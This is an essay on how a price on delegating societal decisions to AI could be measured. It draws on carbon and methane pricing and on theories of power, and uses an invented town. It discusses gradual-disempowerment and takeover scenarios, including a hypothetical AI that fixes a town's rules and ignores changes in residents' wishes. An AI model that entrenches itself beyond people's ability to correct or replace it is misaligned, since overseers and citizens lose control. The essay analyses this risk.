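# Choosing a unit of account for human control over societal decisions

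## What would a price on delegated decisions be attached to?

Companies, public offices and households now leave many of their choices to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, a bank lets a model approve small loans, or a city lets one sort benefit claims. A delegated decision is a choice that a person or institution could have made but left to an AI system. Most of these decisions do little harm individually, and many are improvements. But if people hand over enough of them, they may no longer have much say in how their society runs.

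Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as machines become the more competitive option in one role after another, from factory work and management to art and companionship. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar story of a sudden AI takeover, and argues that people could lose influence without a coup or AI systems plotting together. Influence here means the difference that someone makes, or could make, to an outcome. People have some of it through channels that exist for the purpose, such as votes and consumer choice. The rest comes from the fact that economies, states and cultures cannot function without human participation. For example, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to give them representation, but it would have much less reason to do so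 if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits.

On this account, the losses also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on influencing law and public opinion, and favorable laws then speed up the replacement. Anyone who refuses to replace people risks losing to a competitor who does. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be irreversible and could plausibly end in human extinction.

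In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux grants that each decision to delegate might make perfect sense. He worries that thousands or millions of them add up to a situation in which "no human is really deciding anything".

Delegation is different from disempowerment. People have always handed decisions to ministers, doctors and fund managers while keeping the power to change the rules or dismiss the delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring about a civilisational catastrophe, defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence combined with the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. The narrower word "control" therefore refers to influence that people can direct to an outcome they want and can take back later. A town that lets software issue its parking permits, and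 could switch the software off next month, has given up some influence over permits but perhaps very little control.

The case for charging people who delegate therefore depends on a further claim, that an ordinary delegation, even a sensible one, makes the general loss a little larger or a little more likely. There is little evidence for this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is the first large systematic study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, but it covers individual users, such as people who appear to follow an assistant's script for a personal decision word for word. Whether a whole society is losing control of its institutions is still mostly a matter of argument. But if the claim is true, what would the charge be for?

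### Per what?

When the person who acts keeps the gain and the loss spreads thinly over everyone else, economists' standard treatment is to set a per-act price, a cost assigned to a single act for its small contribution to a large shared harm. The best-known example is the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the present and future damage worldwide from one additional metric ton of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate is $190 a ton in 2020 dollars, or about $240 in 2026 dollars. *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Prest, 2026) uses a made-up example to show how such a figure can change a decision. A state agency is choosing among three building upgrades. Option A costs $400 and emits two tons, B costs $500 and emits one, and C costs $800 and emits none. A is cheapest if emissions are ignored, but at $190 a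 ton the totals become $780, $690 and $800, so B is cheapest.

The agency could do that sum because it had both the dollars and the tons for each option. Without the tons, the $190 would have been useless. If a panel of experts announced that lost human control costs society three euros, an office manager about to let an AI system answer the mail and choose the suppliers could not work out what she owed. The three euros might apply to every letter, every thousand euros of supplies, or every percentage point of the office's decisions that the system takes over. Each reading produces a different bill and a different view of which delegation is expensive.

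The panel left out a unit of account, the quantity in which people count a harm and to which they attach its price. Tax scholars know this problem as the choice of a tax base. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, write that the base of a corrective tax should approximate the harmful activity or its closest measurable proxy. They add that two bases aimed at the same harm can create different incentives. A tax that depends on how much an AI company pays the creators of its training data gives it a different incentive from one that depends on how many creators it pays. Because the unit affects behavior, its choice should not be left until after the price is set. The ton works very well as a unit for carbon dioxide, and any unit for lost control would have to meet the conditions that make the ton work.

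### What researchers already measure

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. Their cultural indicators include the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become. In politics, they would track AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and security services, whether traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

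These measures describe a whole society, as average global temperature describes the climate. Suppose that AI systems primarily make 400 of a country's 1,000 major corporate decisions in some year. The measure is then 40 percent, which is useful to know and may be alarming if it was 10 percent two years earlier. But a company's board could not use that figure alone to work out how much harm its next delegation would do to everyone else. Someone would also have to estimate how much one delegation changes the measure and how much harm that change does. Climate economists have a method for making this kind of estimate for emissions, but there is no equivalent for delegation. The calculation that Prest describes starts with projections of population, growth and emissions, runs them through a climate model, estimates the resulting damage, and converts it to a value in today's money.

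In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how human decision-making erodes. They propose three, all based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. The metrics are how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and how many humans and how many AI systems belong to them. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests simpler measures: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. All of these describe the state of a deciding body and don't put a charge on an act of delegation.

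### Prices that come close

No published work sets a price on each act of delegation to account for the control people lose. Several proposals price something related, and the units they use are instructive.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives a tax on each task that a firm automates, which is the closest precedent in form for a price on delegated decisions. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving in wages, but workers are also customers, so the fall in their spending hits every firm in the industry. The remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge per unit equal to the harm that falls on others. If each automated task costs the industry ℓ in lost sales and there are N firms, the right tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the paper's illustrative values, workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30 percent of the wages they lose.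 If we also assume a wage of 100 euros per task, each automated task destroys 35 euros of sales. With ten firms, the one that automates bears 3.50 euros of this loss and pays the other 31.50 in tax.

That is a complete per-act price, with a unit, a formula and a reason for the amount. But it is a price on lost consumer demand, and the formula gives odd results if the goal is to protect human control. With a single firm in the industry, 1 − 1/N is zero and so is the tax, because a monopolist already bears the entire loss of sales. A monopolist that automated every job would owe nothing, even though someone worried about disempowerment would probably be most concerned about that firm.

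*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) is closer in subject. It measures AI use as the fraction of demanding mental steps that a person outsources to AI, and proposes a tax on that use that depends on how far society's unverified reasoning has outgrown its unaided skill. Meng justifies the tax on the grounds that heavy use by one person makes a general failure more likely, runs down the shared ability to check AI's work, and pressures competitors into using more AI themselves. The second reason bears on control, since people who can no longer check a system's work will have trouble taking the work back. But the model includes only losses of output and skill, not the loss of people's ability to choose where their society goes.

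Other proposals attach the price to running AI systems. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists taxes on the electricity that data centres use, on carbon emissions, on computing operations and on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge users for. Companies and utilities can meter most of these, but the amount of computing a system does is a poor guide to what it decides. A model may need fewer tokens to pick the winner of a public contract than to discuss a film.

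Faivre and Cen survey the field more widely and tabulate eight harms that AI users and developers may impose on others:

- strain on electricity and water supplies
- displaced workers
- environmental damage
- misinformation
- discrimination
- loss of privacy
- cyberattacks
- catastrophic risk from frontier development

Influence lost through everyday delegation is not among them. They also warn that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. Having a say in the decisions that govern one's life seems at least as much like a right as like clean air, so the warning may apply to lost control too. But a critic who thinks a tax is the wrong instrument might still want to know which of two delegations takes more control away from people, and that comparison also needs a unit.

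### An invented town and four candidate units

An invented example makes the candidates easier to compare. In one year, a town makes four kinds of decisions: it grants or refuses parking permits, rules on benefit claims, awards a few large public contracts, and holds one council vote on the rules that govern the other three. The town leaves some of these decisions to AI systems and keeps the others for its officials and councillors.

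| Kind of decision | Decisions in the year | Money in each decision | Decisions that AI makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 100,000 | 50 euros | 95,000 |
| Benefit claims | 2,000 | 5,000 euros | 1,000 |
| Contract awards | 20 | 5 million euros | 5 |
| Council vote on the rules for all of the above | 1 | no sum of its own | 0 |

The case is simpler than any real town hall because either an AI system or a person makes each decision. Real officials often sign what a system has drafted, or choose from a shortlist it has drawn up. The money column shows how much each decision allocates, which need not equal what the town would lose by deciding badly. The single vote in the last row could change who makes every decision in the rows above it, and could end the delegation entirely.

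Four quantities could serve as the unit for this town's lost control, and which comes closest depends partly on what matters about influence. The simplest is the number of decisions the town delegates to AI, which counts a permit and a contract equally. The second is the money at stake in those decisions, measured in euros, so that one contract outweighs a great many permits. The third is AI's share of all decisions made by AI and people, which is similar to the corporate gauge of Kulveit and colleagues for a whole economy. The fourth is a voting-power index, which comes from the study of elections and committees and measures how often a voter is pivotal under given voting rules, meaning that changing that one vote would change the result.

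A rival approach measures responsiveness instead of counting delegated acts. Responsiveness here means how far the town's permits, benefits, contracts and rules would change if the townspeople came to want something different.

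## Why does a ton of carbon dioxide work as a unit?

The state agency that was choosing between building upgrades could put the same price on every ton because a ton has the same effect on the climate whichever boiler it comes from. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a ton from a Norwegian ferry adds as much to global warming as a ton from a Kenyan cement works. But the climate effect of chemically reactive gases can depend on where and in which season people emit them, according to the sixth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments.

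When a ton is emitted hardly matters either. Land and oceans absorb a little over half of each year's emissions, but the warming from a single burst of carbon dioxide stays roughly constant once it sets in. Tons from different decades can therefore be added together, and removing a ton from the air cancels most or all of a ton that someone else emits.

Tons of carbon dioxide are also easy to calculate from the fuel when it is sold, without measuring emissions at the chimney. Twelve tons of carbon produce 44 tons of carbon dioxide when burned completely, so a dealer who sells coal containing 300 tons of carbon knows that it will produce 1,100 tons of the gas.

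Finally, warming rises almost in a straight line with the total tons of carbon dioxide emitted. Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of the IPCC's assessment of climate science, report that every 1,000 billion tons warms the planet's surface by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. One ton therefore adds a little under half a trillionth of a degree, whenever it is emitted. People emitted about 2,390 billion tons between 1850 and 2019, which implies about 1.1°C of warming, with a range of roughly 0.6 to 1.5°C. Azar, García Martín and colleagues (2023), in *The social cost of methane*, put carbon dioxide's contribution so far at 0.8°C, which is inside that range. There is little evidence on whether the relationship would still hold if people removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted.

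In the economic model that Azar and colleagues use, climate damage grows with the square of the temperature rise. It is about 0.7 percent of world output at one degree of warming and 3 percent at two, so the second degree does about three times as much damage as the first. The ton still works as a unit because, at any given moment, an additional ton does the same damage whoever emits it. An additional ton does more damage in a hotter world, so its price can rise over time and still be the same for everyone.

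### The condition behind a single price

To put this generally, let x₁ be the number of truck journeys in a year and x₂ the number of flights, and let w₁ and w₂ be the tons that each journey and each flight emits. With more kinds of act, the list goes on. The total is

Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...

A single price works if the harm, D, depends on all these acts only through Q. The right price is then dD/dQ, the additional harm from one more unit of Q, and anyone who performs an act of kind i pays wᵢ times that price. An airline needs to know only the price and how many tons it emits, without knowing anything about trucks.

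Suppose that a journey emits one ton, a flight emits five, and the harm from Q tons is Q²/100 euros. With 100 journeys and 20 flights, Q is 200 and the price is 4 euros a ton, so a journey should cost 4 euros and a flight 20. If the number of journeys rises to 400, Q is 500 and the price is 10 euros a ton, so a journey should cost 10 euros and a flight 50. Both charges have gone up, but a flight still counts as five journeys.

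Economists met the same problem when they tried to add different machines into one quantity of capital. *The Measurement of Capital Aggregates* (Brown, 1980) sets out Wassily Leontief's 1947 theorem that an index combining two inputs exists if and only if the rate at which one can replace the other is independent of the remaining inputs. This condition is called separability. In Brown's example, adapted from an earlier textbook, a firm with ten workers can produce 100 units of output with either three type A machines and one type B, or two type A and three type B. If the firm has twenty workers and both combinations now produce 200 units, they are still equally good, and one figure for "machinery" can stand for either.

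Separability is equivalent to decentralisation, as Blackorby, Primont and Russell show in *Separability*. For example, someone with a fixed food budget can choose between bread and rice without knowing what the rest of the family is spending on clothes. A per-act price depends on the same kind of independence, because the price lets people who know only their own circumstances make decisions that take everyone else into account.

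The formula for Q requires a stricter condition than separability. Leontief's condition allows the exchange rate between two machines to change as a firm buys more of one and fewer of the other. But the formula uses fixed weights, so a flight has to equal five journeys however many of each there are. Brown describes a similar result by the economist Franklin Fisher, who asked when the different capital goods of many firms can be added into a single total. Under constant returns to scale, they can be added only if each good is equivalent in every respect to more of another. Brown calls this highly restrictive, since the sound system in a classroom would have to count as some number of desks.

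Delegated decisions could easily fail the test. Imagine a bank that leaves some loan decisions and some hiring decisions to AI. Borrowers can complain about a loan decision, and either a person or an AI system settles the complaint. Suppose that the lost control is worth

D = x₁(1 + z/100) + 2x₂

in euros, where x₁ is the number of delegated loans, x₂ the number of delegated hires, and z the number of complaints that AI settles. While people settle all the complaints, z is zero, so one more delegated loan does 1 euro of harm and one more delegated hire does 2. Once AI settles 300 complaints, another loan does 4 euros of harm and another hire still does 2. A hire was worth two loans and is now worth half a loan. No fixed weights fit both situations, and a tariff from before the change would charge more for the less harmful act. The bank could still calculate a correct bill, but it would have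 to look at its complaints procedure as well as its loans and hires.

Separability rarely holds in practice, even approximately, according to Robert Solow, whose view Brown reports. For example, the rate at which bulldozers and trucks can replace each other probably depends on how many workers there are. Solow did see one promising kind of case, in which the inputs make an intermediate product and only that product goes into the final one. Two types of generator both make electricity, so we can measure them together by their generating capacity. Carbon dioxide is like the electricity in this example. Trucks and planes have little in common, but both release carbon dioxide, which causes the warming.

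The equivalent for delegation isn't obvious. Lost skill is one possibility, but a council can sign away its right to dismiss a contractor without losing any skill.

Fisher (1969) found in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions* that even a rough total requires Leontief's conditions to hold approximately, unless the underlying functions are increasingly irregular. Brown also describes experiments in which Fisher and others made up data that violated the conditions. A standard formula for the whole economy still predicted wages well, provided that labor's share of income stayed roughly constant. A total can therefore seem reliable for years even when the conditions that would justify it don't hold. If a company always delegated loans and hires in the same proportion, a simple count might track its loss of control quite well, and its managers would discover the problem only when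 the proportion changed.

### Methane doesn't fit so neatly

Carbon dioxide is only one of the greenhouse gases. To get a single total, governments convert the others with equivalence factors, each of which is the number of tons of carbon dioxide that a ton of another gas counts as. For methane, the IPCC gives very different factors depending on the scale:

| Scale | What it compares | Methane from fossil fuels | Other methane, such as from cattle |
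|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year global warming potential | Heat trapped over 20 years | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| 100-year global warming potential | Heat trapped over 100 years | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| 50-year temperature-change potential | Warming 50 years later | 13.2 | 10.4 |
| 100-year temperature-change potential | Warming 100 years later | 7.5 | 4.7 |

Methane from fossil fuels has slightly higher factors because it eventually turns into carbon dioxide that would otherwise have stayed underground. The uncertainties are also large. The factor of 29.8, for example, could be off by 11 in either direction.

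Most of the gap between the rows comes from methane's short life. Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts, but its lifetime in the air is about 11.8 years. If it decays steadily, 18 percent of a ton is left after 20 years and practically nothing after 100. The warming potential adds up all the heat that a ton of methane traps until some cut-off date and divides it by the same sum for carbon dioxide. Moving the cut-off from 20 years to 100 adds little to the sum for methane but more than triples the sum for carbon dioxide, so the factor falls. The temperature scale compares only how much warmer the world is in the final year. By then the methane is gone, and only a little of the warming it caused remains.

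The choice of scale can reverse a decision. Suppose a farming region has the money to prevent either one ton of methane from cattle or 20 tons of carbon dioxide. On the 100-year warming potential, the methane counts as 27 tons of carbon dioxide, so the region should cut the methane. On the 100-year temperature scale, it counts as only 4.7 tons, so the region should cut the carbon dioxide. The temperature scale suits a government that wants to stay below a certain temperature at a certain date, while the warming potential, which adds up heating over time, suits one concerned with how long the heat lasts. The IPCC doesn't recommend a scale, on the grounds that the right one depends on the purpose of the comparison. Allan and colleagues point out that the scale can even change the date on which a country's greenhouse gas emissions reach net zero.

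The effect of a ton of methane also depends on earlier emissions. A herd that has emitted 100 tons a year for decades mostly replaces methane that is breaking down, so it adds little further warming. A new herd emitting the same amount raises the level of methane in the air. Under the standard 100-year factor, each herd's emissions count as 2,700 tons of carbon dioxide a year. The IPCC also discusses a newer method, GWP*, that gives most of the weight to changes in emissions over the previous 20 years. Under GWP*, the old herd's emissions count as 756 tons a year and the new herd's as 12,204, about 16 times as much. Similarly, handing a task to an AI system for the first time and leaving it there for a twentieth year may not be equal losses of control, and it isn't clear which is worse.

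### Should each gas have its own price?

One way to avoid the conversion is to estimate the damage from each gas directly. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) does this, with separate estimates for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide (Bledsoe, Homrighausen and Detrich, *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2024).

Azar and colleagues estimate that a ton of methane emitted in 2020 does about $4,000 of damage, with a range of $880 to $8,100, and that a ton of carbon dioxide does $192. Methane is therefore 21 times as costly. Multiplying $192 by the 100-year factor of 27 instead would give almost $5,200, about 30 percent above their estimate.

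The shortcut fails because trapped heat is not the same as damage. A warming potential gives every year equal weight up to the cut-off and no weight afterwards. A social cost gives gradually less weight to later damage and accounts for changes in the world's temperature over time. The two methods nearly agree when the cut-off in years is the inverse of the effective discount rate, which is the discount rate minus the growth rate of consumption per person. For a 100-year cut-off, the effective discount rate would have to be 1 percent a year.

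Direct pricing doesn't produce a stable exchange rate, however. Across the cases that Azar and colleagues tried, the ratio of methane's cost to carbon dioxide's in 2020 ran from 7 to 33. The ratio rose when they switched to the damage and discounting assumptions of the economist William Nordhaus. The cost of carbon dioxide fell to a seventh of its earlier value and that of methane only to between a quarter and a fifth, because a higher discount rate matters most for a gas whose effects last for centuries. The ratio fell in a scenario with no climate policy, where the world grows much hotter late in the century, when most of the methane from 2020 is gone but the carbon dioxide is still there. The trade-off between the two gases therefore depends on what everyone else emits later. This violates separability, but mildly enough that economists can still put useful prices on both gases.

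Supporters of a common scale have practical reasons. *Metrics for methane emissions*, a working paper from Germany's Öko-Institut, argues that people choosing between measures against different gases need a way to compare their effects. Clean Air Task Force's *Focus on reducing methane pollution from all sources, not distractions over metrics* calls the 100-year factor simplistic and warns that careless use can mislead, but accepts that judging a policy that changes emissions of both methane and carbon dioxide requires some common scale.

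For setting a price, charging for each gas directly seems better than converting it to carbon dioxide with a fixed factor. The price is supposed to equal the harm, and the costs of different gases can still be compared in dollars. A fixed factor is simpler and lets a government set one target for all gases, but it makes some charges too high and others too low, and people will lobby to change it once money depends on it.

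A regulator could also set separate prices for delegated loans and hires, without deciding how many loans a hire is worth. But even with a damage estimate for each, separate prices wouldn't help the bank in the example, because the correct price of a delegated loan depended on who settled the complaints.

The IPCC describes a more general difficulty. Emissions trap heat, the heat raises temperatures, and higher temperatures cause harm. The later steps matter more to people, but each one adds uncertainty. A count of delegated decisions would be at the start of such a chain, where counting is easiest and the harm is furthest away.

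### A checklist for any unit

A unit for lost control would have to meet four conditions:

- Interchangeable: one unit does as much harm as any other, whoever is responsible for it. A delegated decision about a parking space hardly seems interchangeable with one about who is allowed to vote.
- Additive: the total harm depends only on the sum of the units. Delegations may instead make one another worse, as when AI both refuses loans and settles the complaints about them.
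- Countable at the act: people can work out how many units they are adding when they act. If an AI system drafts a city's budget, it is unclear whether the city has delegated one decision or several hundred.
- Stably linked to harm: an additional unit has a known effect that doesn't change abruptly. Delegation has no counterpart to the 0.45°C, and its effect could jump when the last employee who can do the work by hand retires.

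## What is it about influence that matters?

Checking for a stable link to harm requires deciding what the harm is. Most people accept that floods and failed harvests are bad, so climate economists mainly argue about amounts. Political scientists and philosophers still disagree about what influence is and why losing it matters. A unit for lost control therefore has to pass a second test, which is that it should rise when, and only when, people lose whatever makes influence worth having.

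One case separates the main views. Suppose the town replaces its council vote with an AI system that sets the rules for permits, benefits and contracts. The system's rules are exactly the ones most townspeople would have chosen, including giving residents parking permits ahead of commuters. But the system takes no instructions from them, and it would keep the same rules if they changed their minds. For example, if shops began to close and a majority wanted to let commuters in, the system would still put residents first.

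If all that matters is whether people get what they want, this fixed system has done the town no harm so far. Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, give two similar examples of people who do well without any power: the slave of a benevolent master, and a citizen without a vote who happens to agree with the majority. Both depend on luck. If we treat the townspeople as a single chooser, the council offered them several possible rules, while the fixed system offers only one. That rule serves them equally well today, but would serve them worse under many of the wishes they might have tomorrow.

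### Making a difference

For the political scientist Robert Dahl, the townspeople have already lost their power. Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) starts with a man on a street corner who "commands" passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A police officer who makes the traffic turn off its usual route does have power. Dahl measures the amount as

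M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that people respond in a certain way if someone acts, and p₂ is the probability that they respond in that way if she doesn't. In his example, a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1 percent, so M is zero. A threat to fail him raises it to 99 percent, so M is 0.98.

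If a public vote to admit commuters would have raised the chance of the old council admitting them from 5 percent to 85 percent, the townspeople's power over that rule was 0.8. Under the fixed system, the chance is zero with or without a vote, so their power is zero, even though no rule has changed. Dahl limited his definition to relations among people, but the calculation also works when a machine responds to the vote.

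Nobody could detect the loss from the town's records. Dahl and two colleagues had this problem when they ranked 34 US senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what senators did before each vote, so they used the votes themselves. By that method, a senator who influenced no one but always guessed how the majority would vote would rank at the top. Dahl calls him a chameleon. The townspeople could also score misleadingly high, because ten years of rules that match their wishes look the same whether or not they influenced those rules. The record would also be the same if the AI system were a real chameleon that changed the rules whenever the majority changed its mind, but then the townspeople would have a great deal of power.

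Dahl's measure is hard to turn into a unit, however. He compares a professor who can make ten students attend a Friday exam with a police department that can stop half the students who park near his office from overstaying. He thinks we can't say which has more power unless we decide to treat the two situations as comparable, because no valid formula combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. The senators' rankings also varied by subject. Harry Byrd was near the top on taxes and near the bottom on foreign policy, while Theodore Green was the reverse. Dahl advises choosing what to compare according to the purpose of the research. That is reasonable for a political scientist, but a tax office would need a single measure for everybody.

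### Options and wishes

Dahl's results also depended on which events he looked at. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He judged people influential if they got their proposals adopted, and found that different people were influential in each area. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) objected that this method misses the power to keep a proposal from coming up. For example, a citizens' commission never vetoed the mayor's proposals, which Dahl took as a sign that it had almost no power. But the mayor was skilled at estimating what the commission would accept, and Bachrach and Baratz point out that it may have been so powerful that he never proposed anything it would dislike.

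An AI system can control the agenda without casting a vote. If 15 companies bid for a contract and the system passes three bids to the council, the councillors have plenty of influence over which of the three wins but none over whether the other twelve are considered. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux considers this the subtlest way for AI to erode human agency.

Critics doubted that anyone could study decisions that never happened. Every town leaves countless ideas unconsidered, mostly because nobody wanted them. Dahl insisted on testing claims about hidden power against actual decisions. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) adds that the idea doesn't distinguish covert control by particular people from a general bias in a community's institutions. Bachrach and Baratz had already answered Dahl that a test confined to decisions can't detect the power to prevent them. They also thought that a dominant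 group might not know it was dominant if nobody had ever seriously challenged it, so hidden power doesn't require a conspiracy. Software may make hidden power easier to study, since a program that draws up shortlists can record the options it rejected, though not those it never considered.

Bachrach and Baratz would have trouble finding a loss on the fixed system's first day, because both of their forms of power involve one party's actions hurting another, and nobody yet wants a rule that the system excludes. The loss would begin when shopkeepers wanted to discuss commuters and had nowhere to do it.

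The sociologist Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that people may never raise an issue because someone has shaped what they want. On this view, we need to know why the townspeople agree with the fixed system. If they get their local news from an assistant made by the same company, they may favor residents because the assistant taught them to, in which case their agreement would be a sign that they have lost power.

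The obvious difficulty is saying what people would have wanted otherwise, or what is really good for them. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* discusses Lukes's example of steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with badly polluted air. Lukes saw this as domination, but he assumed that they could have had cleaner air without losing their jobs. If they couldn't, they may have preferred to keep the jobs. In 2005 Lukes conceded that people have many conflicting interests, and that power can benefit those subject to it, as with seat-belt laws, teaching and parenting. But he continued to define power partly in terms of interests. In 2015 he answered Dahl's objections by saying that if we need interests to understand power, we may just have to face the difficulties.

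Baldwin prefers to define power and interests separately and then investigate how they are related. This seems right for a unit of account, because otherwise nobody could calculate a charge without first settling what is good for everyone in town. But Lukes's worry still applies. If an AI system helped form people's wishes, the fact that those wishes are satisfied is weak evidence that people are in control.

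Baldwin also argues that Dahl's general definition of power always covered hidden agendas and shaped wishes, and Lukes now accepts this. The dispute between Dahl and Lukes was largely about where researchers should look for power. Dahl did change his definition of influence in 1976, so that it started from a person's preferences instead of her actions. This makes it easier to count the influence of the commission that never needed to object. It also suggests asking whether the rules of the fixed system would be different if the townspeople wanted something else.

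### Votes and persuasion

Treating the townspeople as one body leaves out how they share power among themselves, a question the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin addressed in 1987. As Josse explains in *Dworkin and Political Equality*, Dworkin began with the principle that a government must treat all citizens with equal concern, which could be a demand about the results of politics or about its procedures. He then distinguished two kinds of political power. Impact is the difference someone can make alone, for example by voting. Influence, in Dworkin's sense, also includes the difference she can make by persuading others.

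A shopkeeper and the editor of the local newspaper have one vote each, so their impact is the same, but the editor may have more influence by swaying hundreds of other voters. Dworkin didn't think equality required giving them the same influence, since the town could do that only by restricting how well or how often people argue. Under the fixed system, neither has any impact or influence on the rules, because residents would still come first even if the editor persuaded the entire town to welcome commuters.

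But Dworkin cared deeply about whether political decisions distribute resources fairly, so one could object that he should have no complaint about a machine that always makes fair decisions. He answered that voting, besides producing results, confirms that each person is a full member of the community and lets people act on their moral convictions. The fixed system excludes everyone equally, so it insults nobody in particular, but it takes away one way for people to act on their convictions.

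Dworkin also thought that only some questions should depend on what people want. The choice between building a sports centre and a road should depend on which one people prefer, but whether employers may discriminate by race should not depend on how popular discrimination is. The fixed system makes a mistake if it ignores a change of mind about parking. But if a majority wanted to refuse benefits to an unpopular minority, a system that ignored the majority would be doing what many constitutions require of judges. A unit that counts every drop in responsiveness as a loss would count this as a loss too.

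### From influence to control

People can make a large difference without getting what they want. Dahl imagines a son who would otherwise stay home on Saturday but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. The father has a strong effect on him, and M is −1. The philosopher Philip Pettit compares someone waving his arms in an intersection with a police officer directing traffic. Both affect the drivers, but only the officer controls them, because her signals produce a pattern.

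Pettit (2012) applies the same distinction to democracy in *On the People's Terms*, arguing that popular influence has to support a direction and not be merely "wayward". If the town replaced the fixed system with one that changed a rule at random after every public vote, the townspeople would regain influence but not control.

In the chapter *Democratic control*, Pettit says that people control their state when they have individualized, unconditioned and efficacious influence that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. Roughly, each person has a share in the influence, it doesn't depend on anyone else's goodwill, and it works. The goodwill condition comes from his theory of domination. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes. She has latitude but not freedom, because she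 speaks with the employer's permission.

Pettit would therefore object to the fixed system from the first day. He would also object to some systems that respond perfectly. Suppose an AI system follows every public vote, but the company that owns it can turn this feature off whenever it likes. The townspeople would score as high as possible on Dahl's formula, since the rules change when they want them to. Pettit would object that they get their way only because the company permits it.

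The philosopher Niko Kolodny has argued that this standard is impossible to meet. If people are dominated whenever others could interfere with them, then everyone is always dominated, because any group of neighbors could get together and attack someone. Pettit replies that an existing agent that could interfere is different from an agent that could come into existence. Neighbors who have never thought of joining forces are not yet an agent with power over anybody, whereas the company that owns the town's software is.

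Pettit also requires a dominating agent to know about its power, so it is unclear whether the fixed system itself could dominate the town. He counts something as an agent if it reliably pursues a goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representation of them. A team of lifeguards who follow a fixed set of plans qualifies, so the system might too. But it may not know that it has power over the town. If it doesn't, any domination would have to come from the people who can reprogram it. If nobody can, the townspeople may not be dominated in Pettit's sense, but they still lack control.

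A defender of the fixed system could borrow an argument from Pettit. He thinks an assembly of citizens chosen by lot can be a form of popular control, even though nobody tells its members how to decide. People set it up because they expected it to reflect their views, and they would otherwise have set it up differently. The townspeople might have installed the fixed system for the same reason. This defence seems fair while they can still replace the system. Once they can't, their only control is a choice they made years ago, and their views may have changed since.

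### Does it matter who brings the outcome about?

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) rejects both natural answers. He denies that the case for democracy is that it gives people what they want, or that it is a kind of self-government. The fixed system gives people what they want but is plainly not democratic, so a match between outcomes and what people want is not enough. Relying on people to bring outcomes about is also a problem, because a single voter among thousands hardly ever changes a result. Kolodny believes democracy matters because it prevents some people from ranking above others.

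In later work that Pettit discusses, Kolodny says that only another human being can make someone an inferior. He thinks ranking a person below a collective body is a category mistake, and that comparing a person with an artificial person makes just as little sense. On his view, then, a system that ignores everyone in town puts nobody below anybody else. But if the mayor and two engineers could adjust the rules, they would stand above their neighbors, and it would matter little to him that the rules still matched what everyone wanted.

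Pettit objects that this misdescribes what is wrong with having a master. A slave's main complaint is surely that the master can do as he likes with him, and the difference in rank follows from that power. Kolodny's kind of inferiority also exists only if people register it in some way, for instance by submitting, so it would not cover control that nobody noticed. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power can be objectionable, but he finds inferiority to another person more clearly so.

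Pettit's view fits the subject better here. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which people could lose influence without any group of humans gaining power over the rest, and Kolodny's theory gives little reason to object to that outcome. But his theory does explain why a delegation that leaves a few people in charge of the system may be worse than one that leaves nobody in charge. A count of delegated decisions would miss that difference.

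### Five questions for every unit

These disagreements lead to five questions about any delegation. A good unit should produce a higher figure when the answers are worse.

| Question | Answer for the fixed system | Who would drop the question |
|---|---|---|
| Would the outcome differ if people wanted otherwise? | No | Anyone who cares only about getting what people want; Kolodny, if the system ignores everyone equally |
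| Who set the options? | The system or its makers | Dahl, when he counts only successful proposals |
| How much hangs on the choice? | Little for a permit, a lot for a benefit claim | Dahl, when he calculates M |
| Can people take the decision back? | Only if the town kept the right and the means to replace the system | Dahl, when he calculates M |
| Does it shape later decisions? | Yes, because it sets the rules for all the others | Dahl and, for the most part, Kolodny |

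Dahl appears so often because M describes one response at one time. It can be 0.8 for both a parking permit and a hospital. Dahl could calculate it again for each later decision, but the formula doesn't add up the results.

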